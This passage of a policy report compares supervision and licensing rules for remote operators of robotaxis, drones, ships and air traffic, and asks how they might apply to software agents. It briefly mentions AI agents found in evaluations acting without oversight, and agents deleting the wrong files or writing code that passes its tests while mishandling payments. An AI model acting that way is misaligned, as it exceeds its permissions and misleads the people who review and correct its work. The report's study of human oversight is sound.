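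These cases provide little evidence about how many agents one person can supervise. Anthropic's cases were discovered through evaluations and internal use, where a single researcher may start many automated runs and look at the results later. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits what the agents can do even if nobody is watching.

### What incident records leave out

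A single incident can disprove a claim. The Austin case, for example, shows that a car will sometimes follow bad advice. But incidents are a poor guide to how often supervision fails, because much of what supervisors do is not publicly recorded.

Near misses are the most obvious gap. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first inquiry, lists only one source, a media report from Atlanta. St-Pierre reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. The bus in the January case had cameras that film passing cars. A city whose buses have no cameras might record no violations even if its robotaxis passed stopped buses.

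Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo treated the information as confidential. It sent its letter five weeks after the Austin incident, and the NTSB made the assistant's mistake public two weeks after that. As a party to the investigation, Waymo may not have been free to discuss the mistake, but without such an investigation, a company could have kept a similar one private indefinitely.

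The definition of a reportable event can also hide most of a problem. California's new rules require companies to report an "immobilization", meaning that someone had to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Under that definition, the San Francisco blackout would have produced about 63 reports. These would have left out the other 1,500 or so long stops, which are better evidence that assistants could not keep up.

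The city's own records do not fill the gap either. San Francisco told state regulators that these records could not provide a comprehensive view of how the cars had affected emergency response. Dispatchers and firefighters had more urgent work that night and did not always record how long each robotaxi was in the way.

Requests that assistants answer well rarely appear in the records. The assistant's "No" in Austin could therefore be one mistake in 100 questions about school buses, which would be alarming, or one in 100,000, which would probably be better than most drivers. At the first rate, the company should retrain the assistants or stop asking them these questions, while at the second, improving the software might do more good.

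Comparing companies by requests per mile is harder still. A car programmed to request help more readily will make more requests, but it may be safer. Operating conditions also differ, since Aurora's trucks spend much of their time on motorways, Waymo's cars drive in city traffic, and some companies still keep a person on board. Ranking companies by this rate would reward them for reducing requests, even if their vehicles had not become better at driving.

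Companies already collect much of the missing information. Waymo logs every interaction and checks samples for quality, Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations. Regulators could ask for the number of requests people answered, the longest waits in the busiest hour, and the share of answers that independent auditors judged wrong. A random sample of 3,000 answers could be enough for these audits. If auditors found no errors in it, they could be about 95% confident that assistants were wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

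## Licensing rules for established control-room and remote jobs

Air traffic controllers have needed a state licence for decades. More recently, regulators have written rules for drone pilots, supervisors of driverless cars and people who operate ships from shore. These rules record what officials decided each job requires, often after bargaining with industry. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, since a rule may be strict only because the regulator knew little when writing it.

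### Qualifying as an air traffic controller

In the EU, air traffic controllers qualify under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015). Applicants for a student licence must be at least 18. The regulation does not require an aptitude test, but many European employers use one to choose trainees. Trainees then study and practise in simulators until they pass the assessments for a rating, which covers one type of control, such as airport or en-route traffic. A student licence lets them handle real traffic only under an instructor's supervision.

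Controllers also need a medical certificate, which lasts two years up to the age of 40 and one year after that. Even with a valid certificate, a controller who doubts they are fit to work must stop and tell their employer.

The next stage takes place at a specific control centre or tower. After simulator practice with the local traffic, the student directs live aircraft while an instructor watches and can take over. A student who passes the final assessment receives a full licence with a unit endorsement, which permits work only in named sectors or positions at that centre or tower. A sector is a block of airspace handled by one controller or a small team. An experienced controller who moves to another centre must train again for its sectors.

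An endorsement lasts three years at most. To renew it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training and passed another assessment. The unit also sets how long a controller can go without using the endorsement, up to a maximum of 90 days. Someone who has not used a rating for four years must have their remaining competence assessed before restarting unit training. *Regulation 2015/340*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, explains that continuation training is meant to keep endorsements valid. This training includes conversion training when equipment or procedures change.

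These renewal rules fit the evidence on airline pilots, whose recent practice predicted their hand-flying better than total experience did.

Separate rules limit time at the desk. EU law requires each employer to set a maximum working time without a break, but doesn't specify how long. British guidance has long allowed up to two hours, followed by a break of at least 30 minutes. On that schedule, 12 positions need 15 controllers per shift. People in the clock test began missing signals within half an hour, much less than two hours, but controllers on a busy shift are constantly talking to pilots and revising plans. A quiet night shift is more like the clock test, so a single limit may suit one shift better than the other.

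Air traffic controllers cannot operate an aircraft's controls, but they have more authority than a Waymo assistant because pilots must follow their instructions except in an emergency or when a collision-avoidance system directs otherwise.

### How many aircraft a sector can take

The licence does not limit how many aircraft a controller may handle. The control centre sets a limit for each sector.

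European planners often simulate a sector's traffic and add up the time the controller's tasks take. They commonly treat the sector as full when the total reaches 42 minutes in an hour, or 70% of the controller's time. If an average flight takes 72 seconds of work, the sector can take 35 flights an hour. In the studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell, performance also fell above the 70% level.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has used a simpler rule based on the number of aircraft in a sector at one time. The starting limit for an alert is five aircraft for every three minutes that a flight typically spends in the sector, up to a maximum of 18 aircraft. A sector that takes nine minutes to cross has a starting limit of 15, which leaves 36 seconds of the controller's time for each aircraft. When forecast traffic exceeds the limit, traffic managers receive an alert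 and decide whether to act.

An air traffic control centre can divide a sector between two positions. Suppose a sector can take 35 flights an hour and the centre expects 50. If 20 of them cross both halves, those 20 count at both positions, so the two positions' counts add up to 70, or 35 each if the traffic divides evenly. The second position raises capacity from 35 flights to 50, not to 70, because each crossing flight takes up both controllers' time. At night, when traffic falls, the centre can merge the halves again.

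Splitting sectors stops helping when they become so small that handovers take up most of the work. Each split also requires a spare desk and a controller endorsed for that airspace. When a centre can't split sectors further, traffic managers delay flights on the ground. The limit therefore works only because someone can hold back demand, as Zoox does when it reduces the number of robotaxis available.

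An air traffic controller's licence certifies that the person can work in a particular airspace, but it doesn't set how many aircraft they can handle. A controller may comfortably handle 15 aircraft cruising in parallel but struggle with eight that are climbing, descending and avoiding thunderstorms, so a fixed number on the licence would be too high on some days and too low on others. A separate capacity figure describes how much work the airspace creates, and planners can revise it within the hour without retesting anyone.

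### Drone pilots in the United States and Europe

By default, *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (eCFR, 2016) limits US pilots of small drones to one aircraft at a time. A pilot must be at least 16 and pass a written knowledge test, then complete online training every two years. Pilots don't need a flying test or medical certificate, but they must not fly if they know of a condition that would make it unsafe. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and must be able to direct the aircraft.

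Section 107.35, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, bars anyone from acting as pilot in command of more than one drone at the same time. However, FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists this among the rules the agency can waive if the applicant explains how the operation will stay safe. The FAA also publishes sample explanations it has accepted, including some for flying several aircraft. Robotaxi companies could learn from each other in the same way if regulators published the arguments behind the companies' staffing levels.

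The limit of one aircraft per pilot is therefore a poor estimate of how many a person can manage. It mainly determines who has to prove that a higher number is safe. Delivery companies such as Zipline have obtained separate approvals for ratios as high as 100 aircraft to one pilot, and the proposed Part 108 would make companies, rather than certified pilots, responsible for many such flights.

European drone rules depend on the risk of the flight. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/947, people who fly small drones within sight in the low-risk "open" category usually need only an online course and test. Flights beyond sight generally fall into the "specific" category, where the operator, which may be a company, assesses the risks and seeks authorisation from the national aviation authority. The authorisation covers the pilots' training as well as the flights. The regulation sets no general ratio of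 drones to pilots for this category, so a company that wants one pilot to fly several drones must justify this. An organisation with a good enough safety system can obtain a certificate that lets it approve some of its own operations.

The American rule is easier to enforce because an inspector can count the drones. The European approach can account for differences between drones, but it relies on an authority that can spot a weak risk assessment.

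### Germany's technical supervisor

German law requires a technical supervisor for vehicles that drive themselves with no one on board in charge. This person must be able to switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, explains that under the Road Traffic Act, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself in a safe state. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor.

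Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid white line. The car stops and proposes crossing the line, and the supervisor must judge whether that is safe. If the supervisor does nothing, the car stays where it is. The supervisor is therefore in the loop for that decision, but not for ordinary driving.

The supervisor's required qualifications have been more disputed than the supervisor's powers. The 2021 draft of the implementing regulation required an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma, according to Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry association. Bitkom wanted operators of large fleets to be able to divide the work, with staff trained for particular tasks assisting the supervisor. In its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), Bitkom objected that the draft still required these assistants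 to have a formal technical qualification, which it argued would make hiring harder without making the service safer.

The objection has some merit, although Bitkom's members would save money under looser rules. Engineering knowledge may help someone interpret a sensor fault, but it is less relevant to judging whether a car can safely cross a white line. The experiment with coding agents suggests that knowing the work they supervise helps people find faults, so the degree requirement makes most sense for staff who diagnose the vehicle.

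The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. But each vehicle needs approval for a defined operating area, which lets authorities examine local conditions, much as a control centre does for a sector. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the association Bitkom was still asking for technical supervision that would be workable as fleets grow.

### Britain's licensed operator

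Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the organisation holds the licence. A licensed operator takes general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. The operator might be a taxi company, a bus company or the developer of the driving software.

The Act leaves the detailed conditions to regulations and does not itself create a personal licence for remote staff or set a ratio of staff to vehicles. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so Britain's approach is still mostly a framework. Its strength will depend on what an applicant must prove to get a licence. A requirement to have "enough" trained staff would add little unless the company also had to show how long vehicles wait for help at the busiest times.

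### China's limit of three taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set the clearest ratio for driverless vehicles, requiring at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis operating without staff on board. These taxis may operate only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. Buses must carry a driver or safety officer, and in principle lorries must too.

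Officers need training in the technology and the transport service, knowledge of traffic law and the vehicles' routes, and the relevant professional qualification. When the driving software changes, the operator must promptly retrain them. Officers must also be able to take control of the vehicle in critical situations. That wording suits an officer on board better than a remote one. Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* reports that remote assistants at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, never control the car directly but send guidance that the car carries out.

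Pony.ai's own training is fairly demanding. New staff need a driving licence and a safe record, and they receive about a month of instruction followed by about six months of one-to-one supervision. The guidelines do not specify how long either should last. One assistant described a hailstorm in Beijing in 2025, when the cars pulled over by themselves and she spent several hours checking them and calling passengers. The work was demanding, but she did not have to stop the cars herself to prevent collisions.

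The Chinese minimum of one officer for every three cars is much more cautious than Waymo's ratio. If all of Waymo's 3,000 cars had been on the road in February 2026, the minimum would have required 1,000 officers on duty instead of 70. Keeping that many on duty around the clock would take about 4,200 employees, which would remove much of the financial reason for replacing drivers. The guidelines include no calculation to support the ratio.

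The guidelines also do not make clear whether only officers on duty count. Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker now, rising to 26 by 2035. If the estimate counts everyone employed, six vehicles per worker would mean about 25 per worker on duty. The estimate may also cover companies outside China, so it does not prove that anyone is breaking the guidelines.

A cautious supervision ratio does not prevent many vehicles from failing at once. In March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go abruptly stopped in Wuhan. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, which also prevented companies from adding cars, according to people cited in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) called the pause temporary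 and reported that Pony.ai and WeRide had still added hundreds of cars that year.

The guidelines were still a trial version when their English translators checked in October 2025. China has since drawn up a mandatory vehicle standard that includes an override to deactivate the automated system. It is due to take effect in July 2027 (The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The standard places duties on manufacturers, so it would supplement a staffing rule, not replace it.

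In Japan, the Digital Agency's *2040デジタル・モビリティ国家を自動運転で実現する提言* (2026), a project team's proposal, aims for much larger fleets, with one remote manager handling several dozen vehicles. Because China's number is a minimum for safety and Japan's is a goal for productivity, the difference between them does not mean that Japanese cars or managers are ten times as capable.

### Remote operators of ships

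In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships that run autonomously or under remote control. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) notes that the code took effect on July 1 as a voluntary standard for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. A mandatory version should follow on January 1, 2032, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*.

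IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* recommends that remote operators meet at least the qualification requirements of STCW, the existing convention on seafarers' training. It also recommends that they train in remote operation and become familiar with each ship assigned to them. But another clause leaves each government to consider applying STCW's standards to roles in a remote centre.

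Governments had disagreed about this. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records one delegation's view that there was too little experience to decide whether a centre on land could count as an extension of the ship's bridge. The committee settled for general provisions for now, followed by guidance during a trial period and binding training standards later. It also postponed a proposal on how people and automation interact, the area where much of the laboratory evidence would apply.

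Governments may accept remote work as equivalent to time at sea when operators renew their certificates. This makes sense for skills that operators use from shore. It could also let their ship-handling skills fade while their certificates stay valid. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in automated plants.

The code requires each ship to have a document setting out the minimum safe crew, and a remote centre needs its own for every ship it operates. It does not specify a number of ships per operator. A centre with several ships also needs a plan for sharing out the watches and other tasks, and every government that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. Staffing has to cover breakdowns and emergencies as well as normal operation. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the government may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

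Suppose four operators together supervise two ships, and an engine fire on one ship requires three of them. The staffing plan is adequate only if the fourth can manage the other ship alone or put it in a safe state. The ratio of two operators per ship does not show whether the fourth can do this, even though it looks generous.

Exactly one human master must be responsible for each ship at all times. The master may work from shore if nobody is on board, and the code does not limit a master to one ship.

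Operators should be able to override the navigation system immediately, using controls independent of it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before taking over. A workstation showing several ships must be able to pass the alerts for some of them to another workstation, and an abnormal condition affecting more than one ship counts as an alarm. The Chinese and American limits on numbers include no comparable rule for problems that affect many machines at once.

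### Fixed numbers and justified numbers

| Rule | Qualifications | Workload limit | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU air traffic control | Personal licence, medical certificate and unit endorsement | Capacity set for each sector | Instructions that pilots must normally follow | In force |
| US drones, Part 107 | Personal certificate and knowledge test | One drone, unless waived | Command of the flight | In force |
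| EU drones, "specific" category | Training set through the authorisation | Operator must justify it | Command of the flight | In force |
| Germany's technical supervisor | Technical qualification | None stated | Approve manoeuvres, switch off driving function | In force |
| Britain's licensed operator | Left to regulations | None in the Act | Operator must detect and respond to problems | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |
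| China's remote safety officer | Training and professional qualification | Three taxis | Take control and handle emergencies | Trial guidelines |
| IMO's remote operator | At least the STCW level | Operator must justify staffing for its ships | Intervene and override | Voluntary |

Only the American and Chinese rules set a fixed number, and a company that obtains a waiver from the American rule can use a number it has justified instead. European drone rules and the maritime code require the operator to justify its staffing from the start. Air traffic control justifies staffing for each sector. German law and the British Act don't specify a number, although regulators could examine staffing when they approve a service.

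A fixed number is hard to evade, but it goes out of date as the technology improves. If China's taxis come to need half as much help, each officer will still be limited to three. A fixed number can also be too loose, since one person may not be able to manage three cars that all need help at the same moment. A justified number can account for both situations, provided the regulator sees the request rates and waiting times. The seven American companies that Senator Markey questioned would not disclose how often their vehicles needed help. Unless regulators can demand these figures, companies may be able to justify whatever number they prefer.

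### How far a licence suits software agents

An air traffic controller's licence is useful because traffic stays similar from month to month. Examiners know which errors matter, such as letting two aircraft get too close, and can recreate them in a simulator. The controller also sees the same kinds of error at work.

Software agents meet these conditions only in part. Some of their errors recur often enough for supervisors to practise catching them, including deleting the wrong files, opening a security hole, and writing code that passes its tests but mishandles a refund. An examiner could plant such errors and test whether candidates find them. But agents' tasks vary so much that a developer may understand only some of them. Like a licence to control all air traffic everywhere, a general licence to supervise coding agents would give little information about whether its holder could do a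 particular job.

The unit endorsement is a better model. After testing a developer on the payment system's code, a company could endorse them to approve an agent's changes to that system, and require another endorsement for customer records. The 90-day rule would have to count recent success in finding planted faults instead of hours of use, because hours of use made no detectable difference in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment.

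Frequent updates are harder to accommodate. China's guidelines require retraining after the driving software changes, and controllers take conversion training when their equipment changes. A developer who used three agents, each updated every two months, would have to train for 18 updates a year. A week-long course for each update would take about a third of the year, but short tests might be manageable, especially if they covered only errors that the new version made more often.

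Companies could also limit the number of agents per developer by project, as control centres set capacity by sector. They might allow ten agents on a project involving private prototypes but only two on one with access to live payments. When the review queue grew, the company could bring in a second endorsed developer or pause some agents. The second developer would probably need longer to catch up than a controller does when a sector is split.

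### Licensing people or organisations

Licensing each person who supervises software agents would be a huge undertaking. Anthropic's usage data alone came from about 235,000 people, many of whom presumably use agents for work that could not harm anyone else. Testing all of them would mostly burden low-risk users, and it would be hard to stop an unlicensed person from starting an agent on a laptop.

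The stronger argument for licensing organisations is that they make decisions that individual workers often cannot. A developer can be excellent at finding faults but have no say over which model the company buys, what permissions it receives, how many agents run or how long a review may take. A better-qualified operator might have prevented the Tempe crash, but a personal licence would not have restored the second crew member whom Uber had removed. The reported suspension after the Wuhan outage likewise applied to companies and their fleets, where the failure had occurred.

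An organisation can also keep the records that a regulator needs, including waiting times and the share of planted faults that staff find. Britain licenses operators, and the maritime code certifies remote centres, on this reasoning. Europe's certificates for drone operators go further and let a trusted organisation approve some of its own operations.

Organisational licensing has its own weaknesses. A company may write a good safety plan and then ignore it when work piles up, or treat fines as a cost of business. Small firms may struggle with paperwork that large firms can hire people to produce. Staff may find it harder to refuse unsafe work when only the company holds a licence. A controller with a personal licence has a legal duty to stop working when unfit and can lose the licence for ignoring that duty, which gives them some protection against pressure from a manager who wants the position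 filled.

For air traffic control, EU law both certifies the organisation that runs the control centre, making it responsible for working hours and staffing, and licenses the individual controllers. Doing both is expensive, but a control centre has a limited number of desks and an error can be catastrophic. For software agents, the same combination would be easiest to justify where a company gives them access to systems that other people depend on, such as payments or medical records. Personal endorsements could then cover the few employees who approve changes to those systems, without requiring a licence from everyone who uses an agent.

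## Legal definitions of remote work on vehicles and drones

A licensing rule covers only people whose work fits its definitions. Suppose Ana and Ben each help a driverless car get past a broken-down lorry. Ana steers and brakes the car from her desk, while Ben tells the driving software which side to pass on. Under California's rules for testing driverless vehicles, only Ana needs a state permit.

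The FAA has proposed that company-trained staff replace the pilot on many American drone flights. These staff would not need an FAA certificate. The new job titles may reflect a change in the work, or they may free companies from duties that the work still requires.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's April 2026 rules, defines a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the "dynamic driving task" in real time without sitting in the driver's seat. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. A remote driver may also perform the fallback, taking over or bringing the vehicle to a stable stop when its system fails or it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

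When a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant gives it information or advice so that it can continue its trip. The assistant can also give the vehicle a new goal, or alert its software that the vehicle needs to come to a stable stop. The definition excludes remote driving.

Both definitions follow SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering association. J3016 is best known for its levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). An April 2025 draft from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined both jobs differently. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies objected that the draft did not match industry standards for either job, and the department then aligned both definitions with J3016.

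The companies' interest in the change doesn't make it a bad one. A shared vocabulary lets regulators in different states compare reports, and J3016 provides a useful way to determine whether a person or the software is driving. It was not designed to measure how much harm a remote worker could cause, but California uses it to decide which workers need a permit and a clean driving record.

Whether a person counts as a remote driver or an assistant depends on whether they control the vehicle in real time, not on how much they decide. In one part of the roadworks experiment by Colley and colleagues, participants drew a car's whole path with a mouse. They would probably still count as assistants because the software did the driving. Someone who only brakes a car remotely for two seconds counts as a driver because braking is part of the driving task.

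Tesla's staff are clearly remote drivers when they take direct control of a car. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car to leave a fast road is harder to classify. Its classification depends on whether the person or the software controls the steering and brakes during the move.

### Duties in California's testing rules

The table compares what the rules require for each job.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
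|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required for each person | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle type and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Company trains and certifies for each task | Company trains and certifies for each type of request |
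| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |
| Fatigue | Company must describe the risks and how it will reduce them | No requirement |
| Hours limits and drug testing | Heavy goods vehicles only | No requirement |
| Vehicles per person | No limit stated | No limit stated |

These duties apply to testing. A company cannot charge the public for rides under a testing permit, so paid robotaxi services operate under a separate article on deployment, which uses the same definitions.

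A foreign licence appears to be enough for an assistant. The rules require "a valid driver's license" without specifying who must issue it, and the company must record the issuing jurisdiction. The rules for remote drivers do not name a country either. The main difference is that remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have a clean record.

Hours limits cover only remote drivers of vehicles that are rated at 10,001 pounds or more and mainly carry goods. These sections set no hours limit for someone who remotely drives a robotaxi or for a remote assistant for a 40-ton truck.

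The truck's remote driver must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers' knowledge and skills, while its assistant may never have driven anything larger than a small car. The company must still train the assistant and test their readiness for each type of request, using training and tests it designs itself.

The two jobs have more in common in the authority they require. Both assistants and drivers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. Stopping in the current path may be dangerous on a fast road. Both must also follow instructions from first responders. An assistant in California therefore needs more authority than giving advice would require.

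Neither section sets a supervision ratio. A company must instead tell the department how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants must be available. The department can reject a deficient application, but the section sets no maximum wait for judging the staffing plan. A company could describe a process based on average demand, which would leave it short of staff in a power cut.

Other parts of the rules give the department some of the missing information. A company applying to test without a driver must describe its safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The description must cover what triggers a request for assistance, how quickly assistants respond, and the average and longest delays in communication. This information would help officials judge a staffing plan, particularly if they also obtained the rates of assistance requests, which seven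 companies would not give Senator Markey.

### The permit that California dropped

The draft rules would have required a permit for remote assistants as well as remote drivers, with a single form for both. After companies commented, the department removed assistants from the form and renamed it the "Remote Driver Permit".

The department reasoned that permits mainly help it monitor people's driving records, and that assistants do not drive, because the vehicle keeps continuous control. It also said that assistants join and leave companies often, so issuing each one a permit would be an unnecessary burden.

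The argument about driving records is fairly strong, since a careful driver may still misread a scene on a screen. In the same revision, the department added clean-record requirements for remote drivers, for whom it thought driving history was relevant. This brought them into line with test drivers who sit in the car.

The argument about turnover is weaker. California charges companies $50 to add up to 20 test drivers to a testing permit. At that price, registering the nearly 300 assistants that Waymo probably needs would cost $750. Waiting for permits could cause more trouble than the fee. But companies must already keep an up-to-date list of each assistant's name, licence number and certified tasks, and the state could ask for a copy without testing anyone.

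Neither reason justifies leaving assistants out of the fatigue requirement. A tired person can misread an image whether or not they are steering, and Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. The requirement for remote drivers is also modest, since the company only has to assess the risk and explain how it will address it.

The department dropped the permit mainly because the new definition doesn't count assistants' work as driving. The definition didn't force this change, since the department could have adopted J3016's wording and still required a permit for both jobs.

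### When advice moves the car

The best argument for treating the jobs differently is that a remote driver's mistake can affect the car immediately. If Ana steers the wrong way, the car turns, but if Ben suggests going around the wrong side of the lorry, the software can check his suggestion against its sensor data and refuse it. Network delay is also much more dangerous when Ana is driving, because she may be steering by an image that shows where another car used to be.

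This protection is weaker when the software requests help because its confidence is low. In the Austin school-bus case, the software kept control throughout, as the definition requires, but a remote assistant's wrong answer still led to a violation.

The distinction between remote driving and remote advice also affects which stops companies must report as immobilisations. If a stuck car blocks a traffic lane for ten minutes before a remote worker steers it out, the stop counts because a person had to drive the car. It doesn't count if the worker instead advises the software on how to leave the lane, even if the car blocks traffic for just as long. A company that replaced remote driving with detailed advice could therefore report fewer immobilisations without clearing any lane sooner.

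Regulators also need to know whether the software can reject bad advice. They can examine this when they review the safety-case description, and the department may bring in outside experts. However, the company must describe its evidence but need not submit all of it. The department justifies this by saying that the full material may be highly technical and very long.

The department also dropped a proposal that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. Companies had said it was unclear which changes would count, and that reporting them all would be a burden. Companies must still report material changes to training courses within that time. If a company let its assistants draw paths instead of answering yes-or-no questions, the department might learn of the change from a new course outline, but unless it asked, it might not see a revised safety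 case until the next application.

A company could test the claim by simulating 300 scenes in which an assistant gives dangerous advice. If the vehicle refused the advice in all 300, the company could be about 95% confident that it would accept such advice less than 1% of the time. The scenes would have to resemble the uncertain ones in which vehicles send questions to assistants on real trips. A vehicle that refuses to drive into a clearly visible wall may still act on advice from an assistant who wrongly says a school bus isn't loading.

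If the vehicle passed such a test, the result would support lighter duties for its assistants. If it failed, assistants who answer those questions would need stricter testing or a second opinion, even though they never operate the controls.

### Part 108 and the end of the drone pilot

Part 107, the current rule for small drones, requires a certificated pilot for each aircraft unless the FAA grants a waiver. ASSURE (2021), a report from a research alliance, described this requirement as a limit on commercial and public safety drones.

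In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed new rules, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Their stated aim was a "predictable and clear pathway" to safe, routine flights that companies can scale up (FAA and TSA, 2025). The proposal covers uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveys.

Part 108 would replace the pilot in command with two roles, which Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, describes from a lawyer's perspective:

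- **The operations supervisor** would be responsible for the safety of the company's flights, its compliance with the rules and the adequacy of its training. This person would need to know the regulations, the company's policies and the requirements of its aircraft.
- **The flight coordinator** would oversee the flights themselves. Only people whom the company had qualified and authorised could direct a flight.

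Neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator would need a pilot's certificate from the agency, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. In *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line Of Sight Operations* (2025), the law firm Perkins Coie also contrasts this with Part 107, which requires a certificate, and notes that responsibility would pass to the operations supervisor.

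*Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, compares the coordinator to a pilot in command with "tactical oversight" of one or more drones. But Part 108 drones would have "simplified user interaction", meaning that they would largely fly themselves and give the coordinator few ways to intervene. Wing's pilots, who have no joystick, already work much like this.

The argument for the change is the usual one for licensing organisations, that the company controls most of what makes these flights safe. Nilsson also describes the approach as performance-based, so a company could adopt new technology without waiting for the FAA to rewrite detailed rules. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable.

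These rules are not yet in force. A 2024 law gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that it was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July 10.

According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the agency reopened public comments in January 2026 only on how aircraft signal their positions and who must give way. The FAA could still change the staffing provisions in the final rule.

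### How many drones per coordinator

According to Nilsson's summary, the proposal bars assigning anyone more aircraft than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, judged by FAA-approved standards. It sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator.

The reference to emergencies could make a large difference. Suppose each delivery drone needs one minute of a coordinator's time per hour, and the coordinator should be busy at most 70% of the time. One person can then manage 42 drones in normal conditions.

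Suppose a thunderstorm forces all 42 drones to land when they have ten minutes of battery left. The coordinator needs 30 seconds to choose a landing place for each, and so can bring down only 20 in time. The company should therefore assign the coordinator at most 20 drones.

If the drones can find landing places themselves, the storm may no longer limit how many one coordinator can supervise. With 42 in the air, at least 22 would have to land without help for the coordinator to manage the rest. The acceptable ratio therefore depends on how reliably the drones land unaided in a storm. A company that relied on results from calm weather could assign twice as many drones as its coordinator could handle.

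The FAA-approved standards will have to specify what counts as evidence of this. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the proposal's distinctions about supervision inconsistent. One supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some situations, such as when a system has passed a particular validation check. Such a check would be a good reason to allow more drones per supervisor if it covered bad weather and lost radio links, but a weak one if it covered only ordinary flights.

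Permits for smaller operations would also cap the number of aircraft a company can fly, depending on the type of work. The cap would limit how much damage one company's failure could do, but it wouldn't set how many aircraft each coordinator can supervise, so a company might have one coordinator or ten for the same fleet. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight.

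Companies would have to determine how many aircraft one person can manage before becoming overloaded, and researchers are still working on that question. DRONELIFE (2026) describes a NASA-funded effort to answer it. The lead researcher, Samantha Emerson of the company Aptima, said the ideal ratio depends on more than the number of aircraft. This supports the FAA's decision not to write a single number into the rule, but it also means inspectors may have little to compare a company's figure with.

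### What the certificate provided

Delivery companies that now fly under waivers and exemptions would move to Part 108 as those approvals expire, according to Nilsson. Some of their pilots could become flight coordinators in title while doing the same work at the same desk.

Drone operators might not lose much useful skill under Part 108. Part 107 never required a flying test, and a coordinator who cannot steer the drone does not need one. In the experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues, video-game players judged their own confidence in automation at least as well as pilots did. Operators still need to know about airspace and aircraft limits, but Part 108 would require companies to teach both.

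Dropping the certificate would, however, remove an independent examiner. The Part 107 knowledge test sets the same minimum for everyone, and the FAA gains nothing if a particular candidate passes. Under Part 108, companies would train and qualify their own coordinators, and a company that urgently needed ten would have a reason to pass all ten. The FAA could reduce this conflict of interest by setting a short common exam and leaving training on particular aircraft to the company.

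Part 108 also shares a weakness with other organisational licences. A coordinator with no personal certificate may find it harder to object when a manager adds ten more drones. The operations supervisor would be responsible for that decision but may not be present when the weather changes.

California's rules avoid part of this problem by giving people in both jobs the power to stop the vehicle. A comparable drone rule would guarantee every coordinator a command to land or recall each aircraft, and the right to refuse more aircraft than they can manage. Without that command, a coordinator would be responsible for a drone they could not bring down. Simplified controls could still include it, because a single "return home" command requires no piloting skill.

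## Competence and authority in laws on human oversight of AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems in general, from software that ranks job applicants to software that helps run a power grid. It requires organisations to assign oversight to people with competence and authority, but lets the organisations decide how much of each is enough. Some other laws apply only when no human took part in a decision, which gives companies a reason to employ someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

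### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

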